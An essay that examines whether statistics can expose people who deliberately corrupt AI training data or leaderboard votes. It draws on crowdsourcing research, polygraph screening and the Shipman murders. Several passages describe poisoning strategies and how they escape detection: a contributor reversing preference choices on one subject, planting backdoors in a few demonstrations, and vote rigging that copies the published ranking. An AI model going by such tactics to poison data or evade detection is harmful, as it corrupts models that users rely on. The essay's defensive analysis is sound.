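Suppose a contributor's record is so odd that only one innocent person in 10,000 would have one like it by chance. The result would be striking if the developer had examined only that person, for an unrelated reason. But the developer examined 10,000 people, so it should expect to find about one innocent record that odd, and has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Green and colleagues compare this to a lottery, in which each player will almost certainly lose but somebody wins. They add that there are so many medical professionals in the world that a one-in-ten-million coincidence is likely to happen to the patients of at least one of them.

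Coincidences also become more likely over longer periods. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random across a year, there is a more than 93% chance that some day will have eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%. A contributor who makes mistakes at random will likewise have some days with many mistakes, and a supervisor who notices one may look for a reason.

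Repeating a test flags more innocent people. If the developer runs its 1% test every month and each result is independent of the last, an innocent contributor has an 11% chance of being flagged at least once within a year, which amounts to more than 1,100 people. With weekly tests the chance is 41%, or about 4,000 people. In practice the results would not be fully independent, because a person whose honest work is unusual in March will probably still be unusual in April. Fewer people would then be flagged, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly. Several flags in a row can look like confirmation even when they all have the same innocent cause, so a second test helps only if it uses new evidence.

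Running several tests at once has a similar effect. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulated a system with multiple screens for dishonest accounts. In the simulation, 14.8% of the honest accounts were flagged by at least one screen, 5.3% were sent for human examination, and 0.53% were wrongly punished. Among 10,000 honest contributors, those rates would mean 1,480 people flagged, 530 investigated and 53 unjustly punished. The last figure assumes that examiners clear nine in ten of the honest accounts they examine. The paper also notes that screens are built to detect atypical but legitimate behaviour, and recommends checking which kinds of behaviour lead to examination as well as how often examination happens.

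Statisticians can correct for multiple tests by demanding stronger evidence from each. The simplest method divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. A developer that tests 10,000 people every month runs 120,000 tests a year. To keep the risk of even one false alarm to 5%, it could flag only records that chance would produce at most about once in 2.4 million tests. At that threshold, the test would rarely flag an innocent person, but it would also miss most saboteurs.

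### How rare is sabotage?

Nobody has measured the real base rate, so one in 10,000 is an assumption. Security researchers have the same problem. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) tested its method on artificial records with 5 malicious users among 4,000 (0.125%). Flynt describes another artificial dataset, whose creators made 1% of the events malicious to match what they believed was the real rate. If saboteurs made up those shares of contributors, a flag from the 90% test would mean a 10% chance of guilt at the first rate and 48% at the second.

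Spying has a longer record, and the National Research Council suggested estimating its base rate by starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994, adding guesses for spies caught in secret or never caught, and dividing by the number of people with access to secrets. The council was confident that the rate of major security threats was far below 1%. There is no list of known cases for contributors, only scattered testimony such as that of Cox's anonymous contractor.

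A developer can't tell from the number of flags whether there is a saboteur. With one saboteur among 10,000 people, the test flags 100.9 on average, and with none it flags 100, but the number of innocent people flagged varies by about ten either way by chance. A developer would learn more by thoroughly investigating a random sample of contributors, provided that the investigation could recognise sabotage. If a thousand investigations found nothing, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of contributors were saboteurs. There could still be nearly thirty saboteurs in the whole workforce, so the chance that a flagged person is guilty could be anything up to 20%.

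Whether a test flags mostly innocent people also depends on what counts as a hit. Among the first 2,000 people in the Department of Energy's screening programme, 85 reacted strongly enough to need further tests, and officials cleared all of them after they admitted to minor lapses. Some officials counted these as 85 successes. The National Research Council replied that if the aim was to catch spies, they were 85 false positives, assuming none was hiding something worse. It had also heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule, so questioning people who passed might have produced as many admissions.

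The same confusion could easily inflate estimates of sabotage by contributors. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) paid online workers to label political posts and classed those who seldom agreed with the majority as "malicious". Its own inspection suggested that they were labelling without reading, to earn more for less effort. Cheating of that kind is probably common, and a developer that counted it as sabotage would greatly overestimate the base rate of sabotage.

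### Where to set the threshold

Even with a known base rate, the developer would have to decide how many innocent people it is willing to flag to catch one saboteur. Let C be the cost of flagging an innocent person and M the cost of missing a saboteur. Flagging is worthwhile when the posterior odds of guilt exceed C / M, so by Bayes' rule the evidence has to satisfy

likelihood ratio > (C / M) × (number of innocent people / number of saboteurs)

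If one person in 10,000 is a saboteur, and missing the saboteur does 1,000 times as much harm as flagging an innocent person, any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10 justifies a flag. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, the ratio has to exceed 100, and the example test, with its ratio of 90, is slightly too weak. The threshold should be higher for rarer offences and lower for more damaging ones.

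C depends mainly on what happens after someone is flagged. If a reviewer spends half an hour reading each flagged contributor's work, a hundred false flags take fifty hours, which a large developer can spare. If flagged contributors are dismissed, a hundred innocent people lose their jobs. The National Research Council advised that, if agencies screened staff with polygraphs at all, a failed test should only prompt a detailed investigation and never justify action against an employee.

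A developer that counts only its own losses in C will set the threshold too low. The National Research Council noted that a government loses more by wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist than by wrongly rejecting an airport baggage screener, whom it can replace easily. By the same reasoning, a company with thousands of replaceable contributors would be quick to flag them, but a worker's loss is no smaller because a replacement is available. In its appendix on decision analysis, the Council counts losses to society as a whole, including those to the person under suspicion.

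Another way to protect innocent people is to require more than one signal before accusing anyone. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models an organisation that plants decoys to tempt disloyal staff and accuses someone only after they have touched decoys twice. If there is only one decoy and innocent staff never go back to it, there are no false detections, but a disloyal employee who doesn't go back is never caught either.

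The same official threshold can also give different results depending on who applies it. The National Research Council cites an experiment in which six experienced interpreters rated the polygraph charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent people on the same scale. With the same cut-off, they would have failed between 27% and 76% of the innocent people, depending on the interpreter. Reviewers who judge contributors' records by overall impression may well differ just as much.

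### Tests that deter

A test that catches few saboteurs could still be useful if it discourages people from trying. This is the best argument for a lenient threshold, which the National Research Council called "friendly". With this threshold, hardly any innocent people fail, some of the guilty may confess, and anyone considering an offence has to consider that they might be caught. The Council thought tests at unpredictable times would probably work better than tests on a known schedule.

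A test's deterrent effect depends on what people believe about it, so even an inaccurate test can deter them. The National Research Council found no evidence that a polygraph draws out confessions more readily than a fake one that the person believes is real. It thought some deterrence was likely but found strikingly little research on what produces it, and it expected that evidence of a technique's inaccuracy would eventually weaken the effect.

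The threat of dismissal should have some effect on contributors who cheat to save effort, because they want to keep being paid. It may have less effect on a saboteur who already expects the model to take their job. A test based on agreement with other contributors also deters honest dissent. A nurse who learns that unusual ratings attract attention has a reason to start matching the majority, and the developer then loses her independent judgement even if the test never flags her.

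A lenient test cannot clear anyone, either. The National Research Council reported that only 3% of 8,784 Defense Department examinations produced a significant response or substantive information, and inferred that most serious offenders would pass. It judged that three such tests during the 15 years that FBI employee Robert Hanssen spied would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage. In the most lenient row of the Council's table, 9,959 employees pass and eight of them are spies, or 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The Council worried that officials would treat those 9,959 people as cleared and relax the other precautions that might have stopped the eight.

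## Can a saboteur be told apart from a careless worker or an honest dissenter?

The test in the earlier examples, which catches 90% of saboteurs and flags 1% of innocent people, is imaginary. Real tests of this kind come mostly from crowdsourcing, where a company splits a large job into small tasks and pays many strangers to do them. Researchers were looking for worthless crowdsourced answers long before anyone trained a chatbot, but they were usually trying to catch carelessness and cheating.

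### Judging people by their answers

The simplest check is a gold question, a task with a known answer that the developer mixes into ordinary work. Someone who gets many of them wrong is probably not reading properly. Gold questions take work to prepare, since a trustworthy person first has to establish the right answers. Some tasks also have no single right answer. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, give the example of translating a paragraph, which people can do in several equally good ways. Gold questions can also miss a narrow attack. A saboteur who cares only about a model's advice on one drug can answer everything else honestly, and will pass unless some of the gold questions are about that drug.

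A developer without known answers can compare contributors with one another. Raw agreement is misleading here. If two people each call 90% of answers harmless without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two workers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they label without reading. But a low kappa doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and a good worker among bad ones will score badly.

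### Estimating the answers and the workers together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. They were working on patient records, where several observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows who is right. Their procedure alternates between estimating the answers from the observers' estimated error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers.

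Suppose five contributors each compare the same six pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair labeled A and B. In a simplified version of the model, each person has a single accuracy, and A and B are equally likely to be better. The procedure starts from the vote, so if 60% of people chose A, the initial probability that A is better is 60%.

| Contributor | Choices in comparisons 1 to 6 | Estimated accuracy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
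|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | A A A B B B | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| Quinn | A A A B B A | 67% | 81% | 84% |
| Rosa | A A B B B B | 60% | 72% | 82% |
| Sam | A B A B A A | 60% | 57% | 51% |
| Tess | B B B A A A | 37% | 16% | 2% |

A person's accuracy is the average probability that their choices were right. For Pat in round 1, that is the average of 80%, 60%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 40%, or 63%. The other step weighs each vote by the odds that the person who cast it is right, which is accuracy / (1 − accuracy). In the sixth comparison, Quinn, Sam and Tess chose A, and their odds multiply to 2.00 × 1.50 × 0.58 = 1.74. Pat and Rosa chose B, and their odds multiply to 1.73 × 1.50 = 2.59. Although A won the vote three to two, the probability that A is better is therefore 1.74 / (1.74 + 2.59), or 40%, and it falls to 7% after another round.

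The estimates settle at 100% for Pat, 83% for Quinn and Rosa, 50% for Sam, which is no better than guessing, and 0% for Tess. Tess's vote for A then counts as strong evidence for B. Six comparisons are far too few to trust such extreme figures, but the calculation works the same way with thousands.

The same choices fit the opposite explanation equally well, in which Tess was always right, Pat was always wrong, and Quinn and Rosa were each right once. Swapping the right and wrong answers throughout and subtracting each person's accuracy from 100%, so that 90% becomes 10%, leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The procedure produces the first explanation only because it starts from the majority vote. If most contributors were reversing their choices, it would label the honest minority as saboteurs.

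The full model gives each person a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, uses the notation e_w[k, c] for the probability that worker w answers k when the right answer is c. If p_c is the share of tasks whose right answer is c, then

P(right answer is c) ∝ p_c × the product of e_w[k, c] over all workers who answered

This distinguishes a strict rater from an unreliable one. A strict rater may label many harmless answers harmful but never miss a harmful one, so their "harmless" labels are more reliable than their "harmful" ones.

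Multiplying the terms is valid only if people make their mistakes independently. If three friends agree on a false answer, the calculation treats their answers as three separate confirmations. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, warns that collusion can be particularly damaging to any method that assumes this independence.

### Guessers, reversers and colluders

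Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, built on this model to find people who answer at random. For a yes-or-no task, let α be the probability that a worker says yes when the answer is yes, and β the probability that they say no when it is no. Their score is

S = (α + β − 1)²

A perfect worker scores 1. Someone who flips a coin has α = β = 0.5 and scores 0. Someone who always says no has α = 0 and β = 1 and also scores 0, even though they would be right 95% of the time if 95% of the correct answers were no.

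A saboteur can do as well on this score as an honest contributor. An honest contributor who is right 73% of the time on both kinds of question scores (0.73 + 0.73 − 1)² = 0.21. If the same person reverses every choice, they score (0.27 + 0.27 − 1)², which is also 0.21. Raykar and Yu intended this, because reversed answers still carry information and the procedure can turn them back. Their algorithm, designed for crowds dominated by guessers, repeatedly removes the guessers and re-estimates the answers. But it too starts from the majority vote, so the honest workers must outweigh any who reverse their answers.

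Before squaring, α + β − 1 is negative for anyone who does worse than guessing. A negative value is the closest these methods come to detecting intent, because carelessness alone rarely makes someone reliably wrong when choosing between two options. It doesn't prove sabotage, though, since a contributor who honestly thought the button was for marking the worse answer would produce the same record.

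In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) consider workers who may follow any strategy. They assume that most workers are honest and treat those with unusual answer patterns as adversaries. When people disagree about a task, one version of their method splits a penalty of 1 among those who said yes and another penalty of 1 among those who said no. If nine people say yes and one says no, each of the nine gets 1/9 and the dissenter gets 1. The method averages each person's penalties over all their tasks.

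On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the worst records improved the accuracy of the final answers by 9.8% on average. This suggests that those workers' answers were unhelpful, but not that any of them meant harm. Jagabathula and colleagues also define the right answer to a subjective question as the population's majority opinion. If a nurse is the only one to reject a reassuring medical answer, she is therefore wrong by definition, and her penalty is nine times that of each layperson who approved it.

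They also proved that even if honest workers never make mistakes, k clever adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers, so no such method can tell the two groups apart better than a coin toss would. Honest workers who make many mistakes are also hard to separate from adversaries. When adversaries say yes to everything, the guarantee of correct classification covers only honest workers who are more reliable than average.

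*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* recovers workers' error rates even when almost half of the workforce colludes perfectly. Steinhardt and colleagues allow a dishonest majority, provided the manager does some of the rating. They reason that reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a large cluster. If at least a fifth of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the cluster that agrees with those ratings. Without the manager's ratings, a dishonest group could imitate the structure of the honest one exactly, just as Tess's record mirrors Pat's.

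The number of ratings each person must give doesn't grow with the size of the workforce, but it grows quickly as reliable raters become rarer. If α now stands for the share of reliable raters and ε for the tolerated loss of quality, the guarantee requires a number of ratings per person proportional to 1 / (α³ε⁴), so halving the share of reliable raters multiplies each person's work by eight.

This approach could protect the nurse, because a minority can win if the manager agrees with it. A medical expert who checked a few of the disputed answers might side with her against ninety laypeople. But the manager then decides who counts as reliable, and an honest contributor who disagrees with the manager is no safer than before. The method also selects good items without accusing anyone, which may be all a developer needs.

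### How many checked items does it take?

Suppose a developer has a trusted reference label for some of the comparisons a contributor has judged, and that honest contributors disagree with it 27% of the time. That is an assumption, but it matches the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with human choices. A saboteur who reverses every choice will disagree 73% of the time. One who reverses a random 5% will disagree on 27% of the untouched items and 73% of the reversed ones:

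0.95 × 27% + 0.05 × 73% = 29.3%

The developer wants to catch such a person 80% of the time, and to expect only one false flag among 10,000 honest contributors. Call the honest disagreement rate p₀ and the saboteur's rate p₁. Over n checked items, chance makes an honest person's observed rate vary by about √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). The developer flags anyone whose rate is more than z₁ of these units above p₀, and the saboteur's expected rate has to be far enough above that line to cross it 80% of the time. Solving for n gives

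n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a false positive rate of one in 10,000, z₁ is 3.72, and for a sensitivity of 80%, z₂ is 0.84.

| Share of choices reversed | Disagreement rate | Checked items needed | Days of work at 60 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 20 | less than 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 80 | 1 to 2 |
| 20% | 36.2% | 500 | 8 |
| 10% | 31.6% | 2,000 | 33 |
| 5% | 29.3% | 7,800 | 130 |

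The formula is an approximation that is least accurate for small samples, and an exact calculation gives 24 items in the first row instead of 20. Halving the share of reversed choices roughly quadruples the number of items the developer has to check, because the formula squares the gap between the two rates.

The figures in the last column hold only if the developer has a reference label for everything the contributor judges. If experts check one item in ten, 130 days become 1,300. When a contributor judges only 100 comparisons in all, the developer can catch one who reverses about half of their choices, but not one who reverses far fewer.

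A person who reverses 5% of their choices will have corrupted about 390 by the time the test is likely to catch them. That is only 0.4% of a set of 100,000 comparisons, and random reversals at this rate would probably do little harm. A saboteur who reverses every choice about one subject is more worrying. If that subject makes up 5% of their work, their overall disagreement rate is the same 29.3%, but their rate on that subject is 73%.

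A developer can look for this by testing each person on each subject separately. With 100 subjects and 10,000 people, that makes a million tests, so the developer has to lower the false positive rate to one in a million to expect only one false flag. The number of checked items needed grows slowly as the threshold becomes stricter, so it rises only from 20 to about 29. But all 29 must concern the same subject, and a contributor may never judge that many. The test would also flag an honest pharmacist with an unpopular opinion about one drug.

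The calculation's least realistic assumption is that all honest contributors have the same disagreement rate. People differ in training, taste and the tasks they receive, so their rates vary more than chance alone would produce, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose honest contributors' long-run rates average 27% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. About 107 of 10,000 will then have a true rate above 29.3%. If the standard deviation is three points, about 2,200 will. Checking more items measures these differences more precisely but doesn't remove them, so 7,800 is the number of items needed in the best case. In a varied workforce, no number of items would be enough to find someone who reverses a random 5%.

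### Dissenters who look like bad workers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (*Balancing Quality and Variation*, 2025) tested whether common filters remove the right people. They needed datasets that still included the workers whom the original researchers had excluded as spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged whether 350 items were harmful. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their own experience of crowd work. The original researchers had identified the spammers from several kinds of evidence, which could include their answers, failed attention checks and time spent.

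Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone with three methods and removed the lowest scorers. The first used average kappa. The second, CrowdTruth, measures agreement but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid and Skene's model and assumes that a worker either gives the correct answer or falls back on a personal habit, such as always saying no. On the harm dataset, removing fewer than 10% of people with kappa or MACE classified them better than removing nobody. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of workers generally moved the average answers away from those of the genuine workers and often reduced the variety of opinion. CrowdTruth reduced it the most, even though it allows for ambiguity.

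The filters worked well on simulated workers who answered at random, but they failed on real spammers because most of them had records like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave unusually fixed answers. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people quite often, whereas a thoughtful person with a minority view does not. This evidence comes from only two datasets, neither of which contained known saboteurs. A saboteur who took some care would presumably be harder to find than these spammers, who were only trying to finish quickly.

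Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, score workers on suspicious answer patterns, speed and accuracy. They recommend excluding only the workers with the highest totals and suggest that a person examine the middle group. They call the lowest group "undetermined", because its members may be either credible or spammers. That label is more accurate than "cleared", and a saboteur who works at a normal pace with ordinary accuracy would end up in this group. A weakness is that the scheme compares speed and accuracy with the group's average, so someone will look inaccurate or hasty even if every worker is conscientious.

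Which raters a developer filters out can change what a model learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many ratings aren't real preferences, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so a developer can't assume that careless errors cancel out, or that a consistent tilt in someone's ratings is deliberate.

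*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which people's identity, beliefs and culture affect how they label data. It argues that working conditions may also shift their judgements, but offers this as a hypothesis to test rather than a measured effect. If a few contributors share a background that most of their colleagues lack, their honest ratings may differ from the majority's in the same way. A filter based on agreement would then rank them all near the bottom, where they could look like conspirators.

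Some researchers have stopped treating disagreement as an error. Fleisig and colleagues describe datasets that keep every person's labels instead of a single verdict, models that predict how each person would rate an item, and models that predict the spread of opinion in a population. If 70% of people find a joke harmless and 30% find it offensive, the 30% aren't mistaken, and the last kind of model can learn both figures. VariErr, an annotation method they cite, tries to separate mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion.

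Modelling each rater separately would also improve screening, because a developer could compare the nurse's ratings with her own usual pattern rather than the majority's. A sudden change would stand out, though it might only mean that she had received new instructions. The test would miss a saboteur who had rated the same way since the first day, because the model would learn the sabotage as that person's opinion.

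### People who write demonstrations

Demonstrations are harder to check than ratings because each contributor writes something different, so there may be no second answer to compare it with. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) applied an idea like Dawid and Skene's to demonstrations. They trained a system on recordings of several people doing tasks such as robot control and chess, and estimated the best behaviour and each person's skill together. They let skill vary with the situation, since a chess player might be strong in openings and weak in endgames. The system learned mostly from each person's better actions and could outperform the best demonstrator.

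This works well when weak demonstrators are trying to do the same thing as strong ones and falling short. But a highly skilled saboteur may write 950 excellent answers and 50 that plant a backdoor. An overall estimate of that person's expertise would be high, so the system might give their work more weight. Estimating expertise separately for each situation would help only if the system grouped together the situations containing the backdoor's cue, and even then there would be no examples from honest contributors for comparison.

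A developer can also ask other people to rate the demonstrations. Steinhardt and colleagues designed their method for this arrangement, in which some workers produce items and others judge them. It protects against dishonest raters, but the raters still have to recognise a bad demonstration. A rater who isn't a pharmacist could miss a false statement about a drug's side effects.

### Votes on public leaderboards

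Researchers have tested detection directly in a related case, public leaderboards of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes, using the same formula that turns comparisons into a reward model's scores. Companies use these rankings in their marketing, so some people have a motive to cheat.

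Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated such cheating on records of 1.7 million real votes. Moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer than a thousand dishonest votes. Their test for detecting cheats calculates how probable a user's whole series of votes would be if that user had ordinary preferences, and compares the result with the results for thousands of simulated ordinary users. It flags anyone whose votes are less probable than those of 99% of the simulated users, so it would also flag about 1% of honest voters.

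The test caught cheats who always favoured one model and otherwise voted at random, but it missed those who followed the published ranking in the rest of their votes. Huang and colleagues responded by publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that anyone who copied it would repeat its errors. Larger errors made cheats easier to find but made the leaderboard less useful to everyone else. They concluded that a developer can make manipulation harder but not prevent it. At the time, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, likewise found that a simple check for repeated votes removed 80% of the gain from one scheme, while partial manipulation largely escaped detection.

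Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, since an ordinary person's votes should have mixed effects. They acknowledge that this would miss manipulation spread across a group or confined to some of a person's votes. They also found that a model's supporters can manipulate the rankings while voting honestly, by asking only the kind of question that the model answers well. In simulations on about 100,000 votes, this moved models up by as many as 15 places. Checking the votes wouldn't reveal the manipulation, because each vote is correct. The skew is in the questions, so the researchers propose giving each group of questions equal weight. Contributors who write their own prompts could skew training data in the same way, either deliberately or innocently, because they like to write about one subject.

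We also can't infer a voter's motives from how much their vote matters. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing two of 57,477 ratings. When two models are nearly tied, a couple of sincere votes can decide the order.

Identifying a saboteur is harder for leaderboard operators than for AI developers in one respect, because anyone can vote and the same person may return under another name. A developer has a supplier who pays each contributor and assigns their tasks. But saboteurs are hard to identify in both settings if they mostly behave normally, because their records will look mostly normal too.

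### Why the records cannot show intent

Collecting more ratings doesn't help tell a saboteur from an honest dissenter if both would give the same ratings. Suppose a nurse rejects reassuring medical answers because she believes they are dangerous, and another contributor rejects the same answers to make the model alarm its users. If both would make the same choices, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1 however many ratings of this kind are collected, so by Bayes' rule the ratings don't change the odds of sabotage.

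The developer can use statistics to show that a contributor's record is unusual, by how much and on which subjects. Statistics can often rule out pure guessing and, with enough checked items, chance. An expert who reads the disputed answers may find that the nurse was right, which removes any reason to suspect her. If she was wrong, she may still have been sincere. To learn whether she meant harm, the developer needs evidence that distinguishes sabotage from sincere error, such as a message in which she describes a plan, a payment from a competitor, or other work of hers that contradicts the reasons she gives.

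## Could death rates have exposed a murderous doctor?

A death is much harder to dispute than a bad rating, so medicine offers a favourable test of whether statistics can expose someone who does harm on purpose. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed patients over 23 years, typically by injecting them with the painkiller diamorphine. Most were older women, and many died at home. The police arrested him in 1998, and a court convicted him of 15 murders. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones.

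Shipman's killings showed clearly in the death statistics. A review in 2001 compared the number of death certificates he had signed, for patients who died at home or in his practice, with the number expected from other local doctors' records. Among patients over 64, it found 175 more deaths than expected for women and 49 more for men. That was almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed a year later. But the reviewer already knew which doctor to examine. A monitoring system would have had to pick Shipman out from thousands of doctors early enough to save lives.

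### Adding up the evidence

One year's deaths seldom prove much, but a CUSUM chart can add up weak evidence from many years. It keeps a running total of the evidence that deaths exceed the expected number, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a set threshold. The method is related to the quality control that statisticians devised for arms factories in the Second World War.

Suppose that a doctor should have E deaths a year, and we suspect that the true rate is twice as high. If deaths occur independently, the probability of O deaths in a year follows a standard formula, the Poisson distribution:

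P(O deaths) = e^−E × E^O / O!

If the suspicion is right, 2E replaces E. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio, and most of the terms cancel:

likelihood ratio = 2^O × e^−E

The ratios for successive years have to be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, and since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, each year contributes

0.693 × observed deaths − expected deaths

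With 10 deaths expected, three possible years look like this.

| Deaths in the year | Change in the total | What the year suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.07 | 22 times more probable at the normal rate |
| 16 | +1.09 | 3 times more probable at the doubled rate |
| 20 | +3.86 | 48 times more probable at the doubled rate |

Sixteen deaths are well above the expected 10, but they are only slight evidence against the doctor, because a doubled death rate would produce about 20. The evidence would favor neither rate at 14.4 deaths.

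The chart's total never falls below zero. If the three years come in the order shown, the total is 0 after the first, 1.09 after the second and 4.95 after the third, which is above an alarm line set at 4. Without the floor at zero, a doctor could build up what Woodall calls "credit" in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*. Three ordinary years would leave the total at −9.21. If the doctor then began to kill ten patients a year, three years of 20 deaths each would raise it only to 2.38. With the floor, two such years would raise it from zero to 7.73.

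The floor also makes false alarms inevitable in the long run. A single bad stretch is enough to push an innocent doctor over the line, and any doctor followed for long enough will eventually have one. Woodall therefore recommends judging a chart by its average run length, the average number of results before it raises an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is.

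### What counts as a normal number of deaths?

The calculation is fair only if the expected number of deaths is right for each doctor's patients. Suppose people under 65 die at a rate of 2 per 1,000 a year and older people at 50 per 1,000. A doctor with 1,900 younger patients and 100 older ones should expect about 9 deaths a year. A colleague with 1,600 younger patients and 400 older ones should expect about 23. If the chart used 9 as the expected number for both doctors, a normal year would add about 7 to the colleague's total, enough to raise an alarm.

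Risk adjustment avoids this by basing the expected number on each doctor's own patients. For surgery, Woodall describes models that use facts such as age and health to estimate each patient's chance of dying. For a family doctor, the records may contain little more than age and sex. Two doctors whose patients look alike in those records may have very different death rates because one of them treats the residents of a care home.

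Differences of this kind cause overdispersion among doctors, just as differences in training and taste do among contributors. Suppose we expect 10 deaths a year for each of 1,000 innocent doctors. If 10 is the true rate for all of them, about 3 will have 20 or more deaths in a given year by chance. If their true rates average 10 but vary with a standard deviation of 3, for reasons nobody recorded, about 28 will have that many.

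Statisticians can measure how much death rates actually vary between doctors and judge each doctor against that wider spread. This reduces false alarms but makes a murderer harder to detect. In the example, the standard deviation of a year's deaths rises from 3.2 to 4.4, so ten murders a year would put a doctor 2.3 standard deviations above normal instead of 3.2. Woodall thinks many questions remain about how best to adjust for this extra variation, called overdispersion. He sees no remedy for the extra false alarms from running many charts at once except to set the alarm lines further out.

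### Detectable by 1985, in theory

According to Spiegelhalter and Best, an analysis using a version of the CUSUM method suggests that Shipman could have been detected at the end of 1985. He had killed about 64 people by then, but an alarm that led to a successful investigation could have saved nearly 200 others. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that detection was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on individual doctors' death rates.

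The analysis also benefited from hindsight. The charts that Woodall reproduces from it include only deaths of patients over 64 at home or in the practice. Shipman caused deaths of this kind, but in 1985 nobody would have known to count them separately.

Such choices can change the answer. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because of concern about deaths, and newspapers reported that 80% of its last ten patients had died. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven tests to all 371 of the hospital's transplants. Every test was positive at some point, although one had detected an improvement. At the end of the series, three were positive and four were negative. The chance of at least one false alarm during the series ranged from 0.2% to 28%, depending on the test. Poloniecki and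 colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the false positive rate if someone decides to test, and chooses the test, after seeing the deaths.

Their results also show that risk adjustment doesn't always make a record look better. Among the later patients, whose risk factors were recorded, the hospital had about twice as many deaths as expected from those factors.

### Trying it on real doctors

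The Shipman Inquiry asked a team at Imperial College London, which included Best, to assess whether routine monitoring was feasible. The team charted deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Even after the team adjusted for patients' ages, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, and the data contained little else that might explain the differences.

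The team therefore allowed for overdispersion. It converted each doctor's yearly result into standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary doctors, as Thomas explains in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (2003). In the early 1990s, Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected, which gave him a score of only 1.7. About one ordinary doctor in 22 would score that high in any given year. By 1998 he had nearly 40 extra deaths and scored 6.6.

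When the chart was set to detect a rise of two units, it flagged 33 doctors. A stricter setting flagged 12. Thomas describes the stricter setting as a search for an average "four times higher than expected", but the expected score is zero, so this probably means four units. Shipman was flagged at both settings. However, a year counts against a doctor on this kind of chart only if the score is more than halfway to the level the chart is set to detect. A score of 1.7 counts at the two-unit setting but not at the four-unit setting, so the stricter chart would have tended to miss Shipman while he was killing about ten patients a year.

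Investigators found no cause for concern about any of the other doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best report that, for the 11 others flagged at the stricter setting, a large share of the patient deaths occurred in care homes, which probably explains these doctors' high death rates. Shipman was not the most extreme of the 33, although he murdered at least 142 people during those years.

At the two-unit setting, 32 of 33 alarms were false, and at the stricter setting, 11 of 12 were. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If innocent doctors across both countries had set off the chart at the same rates, it would have flagged about 860 of them at the two-unit setting and 300 at the stricter one.

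The team also used simulations to estimate how well the charts would work. After seven years, the two-unit chart would catch 97% of doctors who killed ten patients a year, but by then such a doctor would have killed 70 people. Raising the chart's alarm line would reduce the detection rate to 82% and the share of all doctors flagged from 3.3% to 2.3%.

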